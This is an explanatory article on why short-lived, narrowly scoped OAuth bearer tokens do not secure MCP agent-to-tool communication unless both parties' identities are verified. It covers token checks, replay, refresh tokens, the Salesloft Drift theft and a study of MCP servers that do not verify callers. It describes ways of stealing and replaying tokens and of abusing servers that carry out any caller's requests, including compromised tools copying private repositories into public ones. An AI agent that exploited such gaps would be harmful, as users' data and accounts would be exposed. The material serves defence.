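# Why short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens do not protect agent-to-tool communication unless both parties' identities are verified

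## How does an agent use a token to reach a tool, and what does the token prove?

An access token is a string that a program sends to an online service to show what it may do there. AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out the steps of a task, need access tokens to use outside services such as file stores, calendars and payment systems. The people who run agents commonly make each token expire soon and permit only a few operations, so that a stolen token does less damage. Neither safeguard establishes who is sending the token or who is receiving it.

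Agents usually reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared set of rules for context exchange, or passing requests, data, tool descriptions and results between the two. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the software kits developers use to build on MCP, a fourfold increase within the year.

Four parties take part when an agent uses a protected tool. The user owns the files or accounts involved. The client is the software through which the agent sends its requests, for example a desktop assistant. The tool server, called the MCP server in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), offers the tools. The authorization server issues access tokens after the user or an administrator has agreed. It may run alongside the tool server or belong to another organisation, such as a company that provides logins for many services.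 *Authorization*, the part of the MCP specification that covers tokens, takes these roles from OAuth, a family of web standards that lets people give a program limited access to an account without sharing their password.

### One file request, step by step

*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes a desktop assistant whose user asks for the third-quarter board deck from the company file store. The assistant has never contacted the file store and has no token for it.

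The client correctly sends its first request without a token, because it has no information yet about where to get one. The file store replies with HTTP status 401, "Unauthorized", and a header containing the address of a small document that describes the file store. The header should also contain the scope that the request needs, such as `files:read`. A scope lists the operations that a token permits.

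The client fetches the document, which lists the authorization servers that the file store trusts. It picks one and fetches a second document from it, with the addresses for logging in and collecting tokens. The client also needs a client ID, which identifies it to the authorization server. An administrator can arrange one in advance, or the client's maker can publish a description of the client on the web and use the description's address as the ID.

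Next the client generates a long random string and keeps it secret. It opens the authorization server's login page in the user's browser and sends a hash of the string (a fingerprint from which the string can't feasibly be recovered), the scope it wants and the address of the file store. The user logs in and agrees, and the authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a one-time code. If the reply also names the server that issued the code, the client checks that name against the one it expected. The client then sends the code and the random string directly to the authorization server. The server hashes the string and returns an access token if the result matches the earlier hash. Someone who intercepted the code in the browser could not redeem it without the string. This technique is called Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE), and an MCP client must refuse to continue with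 an authorization server that does not support it.

The client now repeats its original request with one extra line, `Authorization: Bearer <token>`. The file store checks the token and returns the deck. The client includes the same line in every later request until the token expires. It may then be able to get a new one without involving the user by using a refresh token, a separate credential that the authorization server can issue with the access token.

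### What the token contains

OAuth prescribes no format for access tokens. Some are random strings, and the tool server has to ask the issuer what they stand for. Many others are JSON Web Tokens, which consist of readable fields and a digital signature. Bertocci, in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, gives a decoded specimen with these fields, among others:

| Field | Value in the specimen | Meaning |
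|---|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | authorization-server.example.com | The authorization server that made the token |
| `sub` (subject) | 5ba552d67 | The user who agreed |
| `aud` (audience) | rs.example.com | The server that should accept the token |
| `client_id` | s6BhdRkqt3 | The client that asked for the token |
| `scope` | openid profile reademail | The operations that the token permits |
| `iat` (issued at) | 1618354090 | 13 April 2021 |
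| `exp` (expiry) | 1639528912 | 15 December 2021 |

The times are in seconds since the start of 1970. A token's lifetime is the time from its issue to its expiry, which in this example is 245 days, too long for real use. In the board-deck case, the issuer would be the company's login system, the audience would be the file store, and the scope would be `files:read`.

The authorization server holds a private key and publishes the matching public key. It computes the token's signature from the private key and the token's fields, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature matches the fields. If someone changes `files:read` to `files:write` after the server issues the token, the signature no longer matches.

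A tool server that receives such a token runs a fixed set of checks. The token must be of the right type, and its issuer must match the one the server expects, character for character. The audience must include the server's own identifier, the signature must verify against one of the issuer's published keys, and the token must not have expired, allowing a few minutes for clock differences. The server then checks the scope against the operation the client requested, taking into account any other information it has.

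All of these checks give the same result whichever program sent the token, because a copy has the same fields and signature as the original. The `client_id` field names the client that obtained the token and stays the same when another program presents it, so it does not identify the sender.

Even the proof of who issued a token depends on how well the issuer guards its keys. An authorization server may publish several keys for different purposes, and Bertocci warns that tool servers cannot tell which one is for access tokens. They therefore have to accept a signature made with any of them, so an attacker who steals any one of the signing keys can forge access tokens.

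### Issuing a permission and recognising a person

Security engineers distinguish authentication, which establishes who a party is, from authorization, which determines what that party may do, though everyday talk of "logging in" covers both. In the board-deck case, the user authenticates to the authorization server, perhaps with a password, which the file store never sees. The file store receives an authorization, in effect a signed note that a certain user has let a certain client read files until a certain time.

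The user consented once, when the authorization server requested approval. Dissanayaka points out that the agent may then make hundreds of calls under that consent, including some the user never imagined. The token is evidence of the original consent, but it cannot show that the user wants a particular call.

The tokens in this flow are bearer tokens. The OAuth 2.0 internet standard RFC 6750 (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use "in any way that any other party in possession of it can". The holder does not have to prove possession of a cryptographic key. Keeping these tokens out of the wrong hands is therefore the standard's primary security consideration, and the rest of its advice depends on it. The standard's description of the flow is less precise than its definition, because it says the client authenticates itself to the tool server by presenting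 the token. This is true only if nobody else has a copy.

### Five identities that are easy to mix up

The board-deck request involves the identities of the user, the client software, the particular running copy of that software, the tool server and the authorization server. The specimen token has a field for each of these except the running copy.

A client ID normally stands for a product. If a thousand employees run the same assistant, and its maker has published one description of it on the web, all thousand copies can use the same client ID. Dissanayaka notes that the published description identifies the client but does not authenticate a specific agent instance. The file store can determine from a token that the authorization server issued it to the company's usual assistant on behalf of a certain employee, but not whether the request came from that employee's laptop, a second copy on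 a forgotten test machine, or a different program that had read the token from the disk.

A tool server can also mistake a client for a user. Some agents act on their own behalf, with no user to consent, and the subject field of their tokens should contain an identifier for the client. Bertocci describes an attack that is possible if the authorization server uses the client ID as the subject and lets new clients choose their own ID. A malicious client could choose an ID equal to the subject of a powerful user, and a tool server that checked only the subject field would give it that user's rights.

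MCP messages include a field for the sender's name. The sample request in the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) comes from a client called "my-app", version 1.0, but any program can put that name in its requests. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) describes such names as self-reported and unverified, suitable for display, logging and debugging, and advises developers against relying on them for security decisions. The same applies to the name that a tool server puts in its replies. Since July 2026, each MCP request has to be self-contained, and a server must not infer the client's identity from previous requests on the same connection. The token is therefore the only item in an ordinary request that a third party has vouched for, and that party vouched for the permission rather than the sender's identity.

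### What HTTPS proves, and to whom

The client and the tool server usually communicate over HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, which verifies one of them, the server. When the client connects, the server presents a certificate in which a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers and operating systems trust for this purpose, vouches that a public key belongs to a particular domain name. The server then proves that it holds the matching private key. If both checks succeed, the client has an encrypted connection to whoever controls that domain name.

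Jones and Hardt require anyone who sends a bearer token to make this check. A client that skips it can send the token to an impostor, for instance after an attacker has tampered with the lookup that turns a domain name into a network address. But the check verifies only the domain name. The domain may not belong to the company the user had in mind, and its owner may be dishonest. The encrypted connection may also end before the token reaches the machine that handles the request, because large sites often receive traffic at a front-end computer that passes requests on. Jones and Hardt require separate protection for the token between the front-end computer and that machine.

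Ordinary HTTPS does not prove the client's identity to the tool server. The client presents no certificate, so the server sets up the same kind of encrypted connection with a thief's script as with the user's assistant. PKCE does not fill this gap, because it only shows the authorization server that the program collecting the token is the one that started the login. PKCE's random string is not used when a client later sends the token to the tool server.

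### What MCP has required since July 2026

Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol, so a tool server that asks for no token can still conform to the specification. It says that developers who want authorization over HTTP "should" follow the flow described above, and in internet standards "should" allows exceptions for good reason. The specification advises against this flow for local tool servers, which run on the user's own computer and exchange text directly with the client. These servers instead take their credentials from settings that the operating system passes to them at start-up. Clients and servers may also agree on their own scheme.

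Once a deployment adopts the HTTP rules, the client must send the bearer token with every request, in a header and never in the web address. The tool server must check that the authorization server issued the token specifically for that tool server, reject all other tokens, and not forward the client's token to any other service. The core rules do not require the client to prove anything about itself when it presents the token, though optional extensions can add other mechanisms.

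MCP started with much less than this. Its first version had no authentication or authorization in its core and left clients and servers to arrange both themselves (Model Context Protocol, 2024). The March 2025 revision added a framework built on OAuth 2.1 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The June 2025 revision removed the job of issuing tokens from tool servers, according to a summary written at the time by Parecki (2025), a contributor. It also required clients to name the server they want a token for, so that malicious servers could not obtain tokens (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2025). The November 2025 revision recommended published client descriptions as a way to register. The July 2026 changes require clients to check the issuer's name whenever a login reply includes one, and to keep the credentials from each authorization server separate (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*).

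Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, argues that the July changes introduced no new authorization concepts and mainly made existing trust relationships explicit. The bearer token supports that reading, because the client sends it in exactly the same way under the November 2025 and July 2026 rules. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) states that an attacker who obtains a token can make requests that "appear legitimate to resource servers", and recommends short-lived tokens to reduce the harm. How far can a short lifetime and a narrow scope protect context exchange when the tool server cannot tell who is calling, or the client cannot tell who is answering, and what would it take to verify both?

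## What do a short lifetime and a narrow scope limit, and what do they leave open?

If a token leaks once, its short lifetime limits how long a thief can use it, and its narrow scope limits what the thief can do with it. Both limits hold even if nobody notices the theft.

Expiry is sometimes the only thing that reliably ends access. Many tool servers check a token's signature themselves and never contact the authorization server that issued it, so the authorization server has no direct way to recall the token. Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025) write in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, that cutting off all of one user's access tokens in such systems is extremely complicated and may be technically impossible. If an administrator removes an employee's access at noon, a one-hour token issued at 11:55 can keep working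 until 12:55, while a five-minute token issued at the same time expires at noon.

Stolen browser logins give some idea of how much expiry can help. Okta's *signing in without actually signing in* examines a collection of login tokens that appeared on a Telegram channel on 2 August 2026. Infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved logins, had taken the data from 5,871 computers. On the day of the release, 9,213 of the 9,829 Google tokens and 1,763 of the 2,491 Microsoft tokens were still unexpired, but only 164 of the 561 Anthropic tokens were. These tokens keep a browser logged in and are not access tokens for tools, and the providers may have cancelled some of the unexpired ones. But a token that expired within minutes of being issued would have been useless to almost anyone who downloaded the collection.

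### How long one stolen token stays useful

Suppose a token has a lifetime of L minutes, a thief copies it at a random moment, and d minutes pass before the thief starts using it. The time left at the moment of theft is equally likely to be anything from zero to L. The thief can use the token only if more than d minutes are left, and the probability of this is (L − d)/L. In those cases the usable time is on average half of L − d. Multiplying the two gives the expected usable time:

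(L − d)² / 2L

If a thief waits two minutes before using a stolen token, a one-hour token gives the thief about 28 minutes of access on average, and a five-minute token gives 54 seconds. Cutting the lifetime by a factor of 12 cuts the expected exposure by a factor of 31, because 40% of the five-minute tokens expire before the thief acts.

An average of 54 seconds is still enough for a program to make about 108 calls at two calls a second. That average includes thefts that come too late to use the token. A thief who gets in before a five-minute token expires has 90 seconds on average, enough for 180 calls. If the token leaks as soon as it is issued, the thief has the full L − d of three minutes, enough for 360 calls.

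A two-minute delay is realistic for credentials that someone publishes by accident. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* lists the fastest access times from an older Cybenari test that tracked credentials leaked in public places. These were 127 seconds on GitHub, where developers share code, and less than 60 seconds on npm, a library of JavaScript packages. The fastest access took 50 minutes on the text-sharing site Pastebin and 47 hours on a web server.

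More recent tests also found delays as short as a few minutes. *Your credentials were leaked, so what?*, a 2026 talk at the Pass the SALT conference, describes a test in which researchers entered unique login details into phishing pages and waited for someone to try them. The fastest case took three minutes. Entro's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes a similar test in which the company deliberately exposed working keys for Amazon's cloud services. The first unauthorized attempts came within minutes.

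Most of these figures are record times, so typical delays are longer. The tests also did not use MCP tokens, and the thieves had to find or collect the credentials before trying them. Malware already running on the user's computer does not need to search. If it acts within 10 seconds, the expected time it can use a five-minute token rises from 0.9 to 2.3 minutes.

### Leaks that repeat

The formula assumes that the thief gets only one token, but many leaks continue until someone finds them. A front-end server may log the headers of every request, including the token, or malware may read each new token from the client's memory. When one token expires, the thief can use the next one d minutes after it is issued, and so has a working token for (L − d)/L of the time. With five-minute tokens and a delay of 10 seconds, that is about 97% of the time, or 7 hours and 44 minutes of an eight-hour working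 day.

| Token lifetime | One theft, 2-minute delay: average usable time | Calls in that time, at two a second | Repeated leak, 10-second delay: share of time the thief is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 28 minutes | 3,364 | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 5.6 minutes | 676 | 98.9% |
| 5 minutes | 0.9 minutes | 108 | 96.7% |
| 1 minute | none | none | 83.3% |

A one-minute lifetime makes the single theft harmless, since the token expires before the thief acts, but it hardly affects the repeated leak. If the thief starts using each token 10 seconds after it is issued, tokens would have to expire after 20 seconds to keep the thief out even half the time. Short lifetimes don't help anyone discover the leak, but once someone has closed it, they ensure that the thief's last token soon stops working.

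Single-use tokens protect better against a leaking log, because the client has normally used the token by the time a thief reads it. Galluzzo and Regenscheid suggest considering them for high-risk applications. But a thief who can delay a request on its way to the tool server can still use the token first.

### How refresh tokens undo a short lifetime

An agent with five-minute tokens needs 12 an hour, and users don't want to log in that often. The client therefore renews them automatically, usually with a refresh token. Watson (2026) points out in *OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration*, a proposed addition to OAuth, that a client may exchange the same refresh token repeatedly for new access tokens and that OAuth 2.0 has no binding rule on when refresh tokens expire.

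In Akamai's login product, access tokens last one hour by default and refresh tokens last 90 days, according to the company's guide *Modify token lifetimes*. A thief who can use the refresh token could obtain 2,160 one-hour access tokens in a row, so the one-hour limit would offer little protection.

The usual remedy is rotation. AARC's *Recommendations for Token Lifetimes*, a guideline for research infrastructure, explains that with rotation each refresh token works only once, and the authorization server sends a new one with every renewal. If a thief and the client hold the same refresh token, whoever uses it second submits one that has already been used. The authorization server can treat this as a sign of theft and cancel the whole series of tokens. MCP requires rotation for public clients, such as desktop applications, which cannot reliably keep a secret.

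But rotation reveals a theft only once both the thief and the user have tried to renew with the same token. If the user closes the laptop and goes on holiday for two weeks, the thief can keep renewing that whole time without a conflict. Malware that copies each new access token and leaves the refresh token alone never causes a conflict.

Agents that act on their own behalf often obtain their tokens with a long-term secret. Anyone who copies the secret can request new tokens until an administrator changes it. Some computers also run a helper program that supplies a fresh token to any local program that requests one, so an attacker who can run software there can get a token without stealing one.

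Long tasks make renewal hard to avoid. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts the Model Context Protocol (MCP), links the July 2026 clarifications about refresh tokens to agent tasks that run for a long time across several systems. A client may ask for a refresh token, but the authorization server decides whether to issue one. According to the MCP proposal behind these rules, the server's information about the client is self-reported. A malicious client could register, claim to support refresh tokens and obtain long-lived access. The proposal allows authorization servers to add safeguards, such as a list of approved domains or a reputation check.

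### Official advice on token lifetimes

In September, NIST (2026) issued final, voluntary guidelines on protecting tokens. *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they set a maximum lifetime of one hour for access tokens. Services must reject expired tokens and tokens that name no audience, and must never write tokens to logs. The guidelines apply to the signed tokens that AI agents use, but do not cover the wider risks of agents' access, on which NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA are still preparing advice.

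An hour is a long time by the formula above. Galluzzo and Regenscheid, whose draft had the same limit, write that a single threshold is "very challenging to pin down" because systems differ in their other protections. They recommend shorter lifetimes for riskier resources. Organisations can also adjust the lifetime if they can revoke tokens, detect unusual use, recognise registered devices or issue key-bound tokens, which work only if the sender proves it holds a particular private key. A short lifetime is therefore partly a substitute for checks that the system cannot make. The draft recommends extra controls, including misuse detection and device registration, for refresh tokens that programs use without a person present.

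No token lifetime could have contained one of the attacks that prompted the guidelines. Foreign attackers forged tokens with a signing key that a provider had exposed by mistake. Faulty checks let these tokens work in government systems, and the attackers took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. Someone with a signing key can give a token any expiry time and any scope, and can make another when it expires, so the key's lifetime matters more than each token's. Mascellino reports that the final guidelines recommend replacing signing keys at least every 90 days in high-impact systems and within a year elsewhere.

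MCP leaves most of these choices to the people who deploy it. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a review published by the US National Security Agency in May 2026, found that the core specification relies on bearer tokens without mandatory rules for refreshing them, revoking them or controlling their reuse. The agency concluded that these gaps can lead to replay, in which someone reuses a captured token or message. The July 2026 rules require rotation for public clients, but they set no maximum lifetime for access tokens and do not require authorization servers to offer revocation.

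An attacker can do harm by replaying a request even when the token's lifetime is very short. The NSA notes that MCP does not enforce idempotency, the property that repeating a request has no further effect. If a payment tool is not idempotent, an attacker who captures a request to pay an invoice can resend it before the token expires, and the user pays twice. The NSA's advice includes signing messages and giving each one an expiry time.

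### Scope restricts operations, not holders

A token with the scope `files:read` cannot delete a file, whoever holds it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes what can happen without such limits. If a client requests every scope that a tool server offers and an attacker finds the token in a log, the attacker can use it on files, databases and administration tools. Revoking the token disrupts all of the agent's work, because all of it depends on that token. The server's records are also less useful, because one broad scope doesn't show what the user wanted from each operation.

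A narrow scope prevents this kind of spread. But anyone who has the token can do everything the scope permits, and for some tools that is enough for a thief to do all the harm they want.

If a thief steals a token that permits only sending mail from a finance manager's account, they cannot read the inbox or delete anything. But with one call they can ask the accounts department to pay a supplier through a new bank account. The message comes from the manager's real address, so checks for forged senders will not catch it, and it will already have gone out even if the token expires a second later.

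A token that permits only reading can be just as damaging. Suppose it covers only the folder with the third-quarter board deck, a total of 100 documents. At two documents a second, a thief can copy them all in 50 seconds, slightly less than the average usable time of a stolen five-minute token with a two-minute delay. Expiry prevents further reading, but the thief keeps the copies.

Narrowing the scope further would not solve either problem, because the thief needs the same permission as the agent. An agent that sends mail needs permission to send mail, and an agent that summarises the board documents needs permission to read them.

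### Scopes that are wider than the task

Many real scopes are much broader than these examples. A scope is usually a fixed label that developers choose in advance, so `files:read` may cover every file a user can open. The NSA gives the example of the GitHub MCP server, which users grant blanket access. Its tools may be able to read and write in all of a user's private and public repositories (the folders where developers keep their code). This allowed malicious or compromised tools to copy sensitive content from private repositories into public ones without the user's knowledge.

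NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on identity for AI agents, points to Rich Authorization Requests as a more precise alternative. This OAuth extension lets a client describe the access it wants in detail, such as a payment of a stated amount to a stated account. A thief could do less with the resulting token. However, the extension does not by itself tie the token to the client, so someone else could still use a copy.

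### How MCP clients ask for more scope

Under MCP's rules, a client should start with a narrow scope. It should request only the scope that the tool server named when it refused the first request. If the server named none, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. MCP's stated reason is that a general-purpose client cannot judge which scopes it will need, so the authorization server and the user should decide. The list should contain only the scopes that basic use requires, but a developer can publish every available scope, which *Security Best Practices* lists as a common mistake.

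Suppose the agent has read the board deck and the user then asks it to correct a figure, which its token does not permit. The file store should reply with HTTP status 403, "Forbidden", and name the missing scope, `files:write`. The client then starts MCP's step-up authorization. It adds the new scope to those it has requested before, requests a token that covers them all from the authorization server, and repeats the original request with that token. If the request still fails after a few attempts, the client should give up.

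Step-up protects against a thief who has only the access token. The thief also receives the 403 reply, but cannot get a broader token without going through the authorization server, where the user may have to log in and agree.

The drawback is that scopes accumulate. The client requests the old and new scopes together to keep permissions it still needs, and MCP does not require it to drop a scope when the work that needed it is done. An agent that reads files, then edits one and later emails it through the same tool server may finish the day with a token for all three operations. Each new token may therefore permit more than the one before it, even if it lasts only five minutes.

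Tool server developers must also decide which scopes to request at each step. They can request only the scope for the operation that failed, or add others that the agent may need soon. Model Context Protocol recommends a middle course of including related scopes that are commonly used together, to reduce the number of approval requests.

NIST warns that frequent approval requests can cause consent fatigue, in which users click "allow" without thinking. Attackers already exploit this with ordinary logins by sending repeated approval requests until the victim accepts. A user who has approved ten legitimate step-up requests in a morning may well approve an eleventh from a compromised client. Very narrow scopes can therefore weaken the user's consent, although broadening them makes each stolen token more valuable.

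### When short-lived, narrow tokens are enough

For low-risk, read-only tools such as a weather service, it is reasonable to rely on a short-lived, narrowly scoped bearer token alone. The weather data is public, the token cannot change anything, and even a leak that repeats for months would mainly waste the service's capacity. The NSA suggests grouping tools by the sensitivity of their data and keeping public ones apart from those that handle health records, financial information or government secrets. This grouping can also help an organisation decide which tools need stronger protection.

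The data must be harmless if a stranger obtains it, not just read-only, as the board folder shows. The client's requests should also contain nothing private, because the token's short lifetime and narrow scope do not verify the server that receives them.

A tool's use can also change after the original decision. The NSA describes a simple weather tool that someone deploys without restrictions and later reuses to process sensitive data about the people or assets at a location. Such a tool could keep using the same kind of five-minute, read-only tokens, but a stolen one would now expose the sensitive data too.

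## What happens when the tool server does not know who is calling?

A tool server that cannot identify its callers may accept a stolen token. It may also let a caller with no token use access the server obtained earlier on someone else's behalf. Short lifetimes and narrow scopes limit what a thief can do with a stolen token, but they do little to stop a caller who doesn't need one.

### How a stolen token passes every check

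Suppose malware copies the desktop assistant's file-store token from an employee's laptop and sends it to a thief. The thief's script requests the third-quarter board deck, with the token in the usual header. The file store runs its checks:

| Check | What the file store compares | Result for the thief's request |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The token's fields and the issuer's public key | Passes, because the thief has changed nothing |
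| Issuer | The issuer field and the login system it trusts | Passes, because the company's login system did issue the token |
| Expiry | The expiry time and the clock | Passes until the token expires |
| Audience | The audience field and its own identifier | Passes, because the thief is using the token at the server it names |
| Scope | The permitted operations and the requested one | Passes, because the thief only wants to read |

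The audience check would stop the thief from using the token at the company's mail server, because the token contains the file store's identifier, but it would not stop the thief from using it at the file store itself.

Neither HTTPS nor the client's self-reported name reveals that a caller is using a stolen token. A server can look for other signs, such as an unfamiliar network address or a request at three in the morning, but it won't find them by checking the token.

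### The Salesloft Drift theft of August 2025

Attackers replayed stolen tokens on a large scale in the summer of 2025. The tokens belonged to Drift, Salesloft's AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to customers. Companies could connect Drift to other services, including Salesforce, where many keep customer records. These connections used OAuth tokens, the same kind of credential that MCP uses.

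According to The Record, the security firm Mandiant investigated the theft and found that the attackers had access to a Salesloft GitHub account from March to June 2025, and later entered Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and stole the tokens for customers' integrations.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers then used the tokens to export large volumes of data from companies' Salesforce accounts, from as early as 8 August until at least 18 August. The attackers searched this data for passwords and keys to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens on 20 August. The investigators, from Google and Mandiant, found no vulnerability in Salesforce's core platform behind the thefts; Salesforce had answered requests that carried valid tokens.

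Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations potentially affected by the Salesloft Drift attack. By the following month, nearly 40 companies had publicly disclosed that they were affected (CyberScoop, *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*).

One victim, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a timeline of the attack. The attackers first logged in to its Salesforce account on the evening of 12 August and listed the kinds of record it held. Over the next two days they studied how Cloudflare stored its support cases, counted its accounts and users, and looked up how many requests Salesforce would allow. They returned on 16 August to count the support cases. On 17 August they exported the text of the cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds, then deleted the export job 24 seconds later to hide it.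 Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text, where customers had pasted them while asking for help. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

### How long the Drift tokens lasted

The attackers in the Drift case had long-lived tokens, so the case does not show that short-lived tokens fail. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) says they stole refresh tokens. By default, a Salesforce refresh token works until the user or an administrator revokes it, though Drift may have used a different setting. The security company Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July, but its chief information security officer told CyberScoop that the company's token was still active when the attackers used it. Zscaler had planned to retire the token at the end of August.

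Short-lived tokens would have made the attack on Cloudflare harder. The attackers used the stolen credential repeatedly over about four and a half days. With five-minute access tokens and no way to renew them, they would have had to steal a new token for almost every visit. But one token would have lasted long enough for the final export, so attackers who already knew what they wanted and stole a token soon after it was issued could have taken the same data.

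The case is also not a fair test of narrow scopes, because Drift's credential could read the text of Cloudflare's support cases, although Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact it. Cloudflare now advises companies to give outside applications the minimum access they need. One limit did hold for the tokens that the attackers stole for Drift's email integration. Those tokens worked only for the Google accounts that customers had set up to use the integration, not for other accounts in the same company.

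The case is better evidence of what a server fails to detect when it does not check its caller. The attackers also tried to use a stolen Drift token against Okta, a company that sells login systems. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), the attempts failed because Okta had configured Salesforce to accept connections only from approved network addresses, and the attackers connected from another address.

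A network address is weak evidence of identity, however, because any program on an approved network passes the check. The attackers had been inside Drift's own cloud systems, and requests sent from there might have come from approved addresses. Setting up address restrictions also takes manual work and help from every supplier involved, Okta's chief security officer told CyberScoop, and Okta says that many online services do not offer them. The security officer argued that key-bound tokens could have prevented the thefts altogether. Okta sells products that support these tokens, but the argument does not depend on that, because a copied token would have been useless without the matching private key.

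Salesforce has since tightened its rules for partners whose applications connect to customers' accounts. *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps* gave partners until 11 May 2026 to turn on refresh token rotation and a 30-day limit on unused refresh tokens. Partners must also list the network addresses, at most 256, from which their applications may renew tokens. The list would stop a thief at any other address from using a stolen refresh token, but it would not by itself stop someone who had copied a current access token, because it applies to renewals.

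### Callers who need no token

Many tool servers are intermediaries. A tool server for the workplace messaging service Slack, for example, forwards agents' requests to Slack using its own credential. Each request carries only that credential to identify its sender, so Slack cannot tell which agent made it. If the tool server does not verify the caller's identity either, anyone who can reach it can post messages through it without stealing a credential.

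Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, call this problem caller identity confusion. They describe three ways in which tool servers handle authorization:

- Some servers make no checks and carry out every request.
- Others obtain authorization once, store the result and use it for all later requests, whoever sends them.
- A smaller number tie the authorization to a particular caller and require a new one when the caller changes.

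A tool server can prevent one caller from using another's authorization only if it ties that authorization to the caller. To exploit a server that does not, an attacker must be able to send it requests. If the server stores its authorization, a legitimate user must also have already logged in. The attacker does not need to control the server or see its credentials.

The researchers blame how developers write tool servers, not the MCP specification. A server that follows MCP's authorization rules for HTTP checks a token on every request, but those rules are optional.

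### How the researchers looked for the problem

Huang and colleagues built MCPAuthChecker, a program that analyses a server's code and then runs the server to test the unclear cases. It first uses CodeQL, a system for searching software by its structure, to find the points at which an agent's request triggers an action. The program recognises seven of the many ways developers connect requests to code.

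MCPAuthChecker follows the possible paths through the code from each starting point to sensitive operations, such as running a command or reading a file. For each path, it records whether and when the code checks authorization and whether the result depends on the caller, ignoring checks elsewhere in the program.

A server's code does not always show whether the server checks who is calling. For example, the server may check a stored record that someone has logged in, but the code does not show whether that person is making the current request. In such cases, MCPAuthChecker runs the server and sends it requests. If a sensitive operation succeeds without a login prompt or an error, MCPAuthChecker concludes that the existing authorization covers the request. This shows that the server did not require a new login, but it is weaker evidence that the server would have accepted a different caller,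 because a server that recognised the test caller would also have allowed the request.

### What they found

The researchers collected 6,137 tool servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript from public sources and judged 2,846 of them (46.4%) insecure. Their breakdown by category covers only about 5,400 servers, which they sorted as follows:

| Result | Servers | Share of the 5,400 |
|---|---|---|
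| Checks authorization correctly on every request | 2,554 | 47.3% |
| Makes no checks | 1,279 | 23.7% |
| Checks once and stores the result | 242 | 4.5% |
| Checks while running, but relies on stored state or checks inconsistently | 1,639 | 30.4% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some servers have more than one kind of fault. Few servers check once and store the result. Most of the faults are missing checks or checks that the researchers considered unreliable, and deciding whether a check is unreliable takes more judgement than deciding whether it is missing.

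Huang and colleagues single out developer tools, such as servers that edit code or run commands, because 52% of those they sorted were insecure. That is about average for the sorted servers, of which 52.7% were insecure. The lower overall figure of 46.4% is a share of all the servers the researchers collected, so it is not directly comparable. Developer tools still account for the largest number of insecure servers, about 1,850, and they often combine several powerful functions.

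Popular projects checked authorization correctly less often than little-known ones. Of the 66 sorted projects with more than 1,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, only 23 (35%) did so, compared with 48% of projects with 50 stars or fewer, though the popular group is small.

The consequences can range from leaked messages to control of a whole computer. One server in the study runs the version-control program Git with whatever instructions it receives. Git's settings can name another program to run, so a caller can run any command on the server's computer. Other servers let a caller move the mouse, type and take screenshots. A Slack server and a server for examining Amazon cloud costs each log in once, with powerful credentials, and then carry out any caller's requests.

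In a separate check of 87 popular projects, the researchers found eight with authentication problems that could let attackers run commands remotely. Others had already reported two of the problems, and the developers of a third project had fixed theirs in the latest release. The researchers were still in the disclosure process for the other five and confirmed that one had a working fix. They were notifying developers in stages because they had too many findings to report at once.

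### How far the study's figures reach

The 46.4% figure describes published code, which Huang and colleagues tested on their own machines, not on live systems. An outsider cannot send requests directly to a local server that exchanges text only with its own client, even if the server does not check callers. The study does not report how many of the insecure servers are reachable over a network, or how many sit behind another system that checks callers.

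In a hand-checked sample of 100 projects, MCPAuthChecker missed 7.7% of the authorization cases in Python and 9.9% in JavaScript and TypeScript. If it overlooked existing checks, the count of insecure servers is somewhat too high, but errors of this size would not change the finding that the fault is common in published code.

### Why expiry and scope do not help here

Suppose the Slack server's own token expires every five minutes. The server renews it automatically so that legitimate users can keep working, which means a stranger can send a request at any time of day and the server will use its current token to carry it out. The short lifetime would help only if each renewal required a user to log in, because the stranger would then have to call within five minutes of someone's login.

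The scope of the server's Slack token limits what a stranger can do in Slack, just as it would limit someone who stole the token. But the stranger can still read any messages that legitimate users can read through the server. If a server runs commands on its own computer, there may be no token whose scope could restrict the stranger.

The server can reject callers without a valid token by following MCP's authorization rules and checking the token on every request, but someone who steals a bearer token can still get in.

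Huang and colleagues propose that a server should link the token, the caller's identity and the connection when a client first connects, and then check later requests against that record. But their sample code compares a stored client ID with a name that the client supplies, so an attacker who knows the right name could pass. The proposal also relies on MCP's opening exchange of messages, or handshake, which the July 2026 revision removed.

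### Session IDs that work as credentials

The same revision removed protocol sessions from MCP. Before that, a tool server could give each client a session ID, which the client sent back in a header with every request so the server could keep track of earlier steps. Session IDs were optional, as the Agentic AI Foundation notes, but some servers came to rely on them for other purposes too.

Bright Security's *MCP Session ID as Authentication* describes a server that checks the client's token when the session begins and afterwards looks only at the session ID. Anyone who finds the ID in a log can continue the session without a token. If the server does not end the session when the token expires, the token's short lifetime does not limit how long that person has access.

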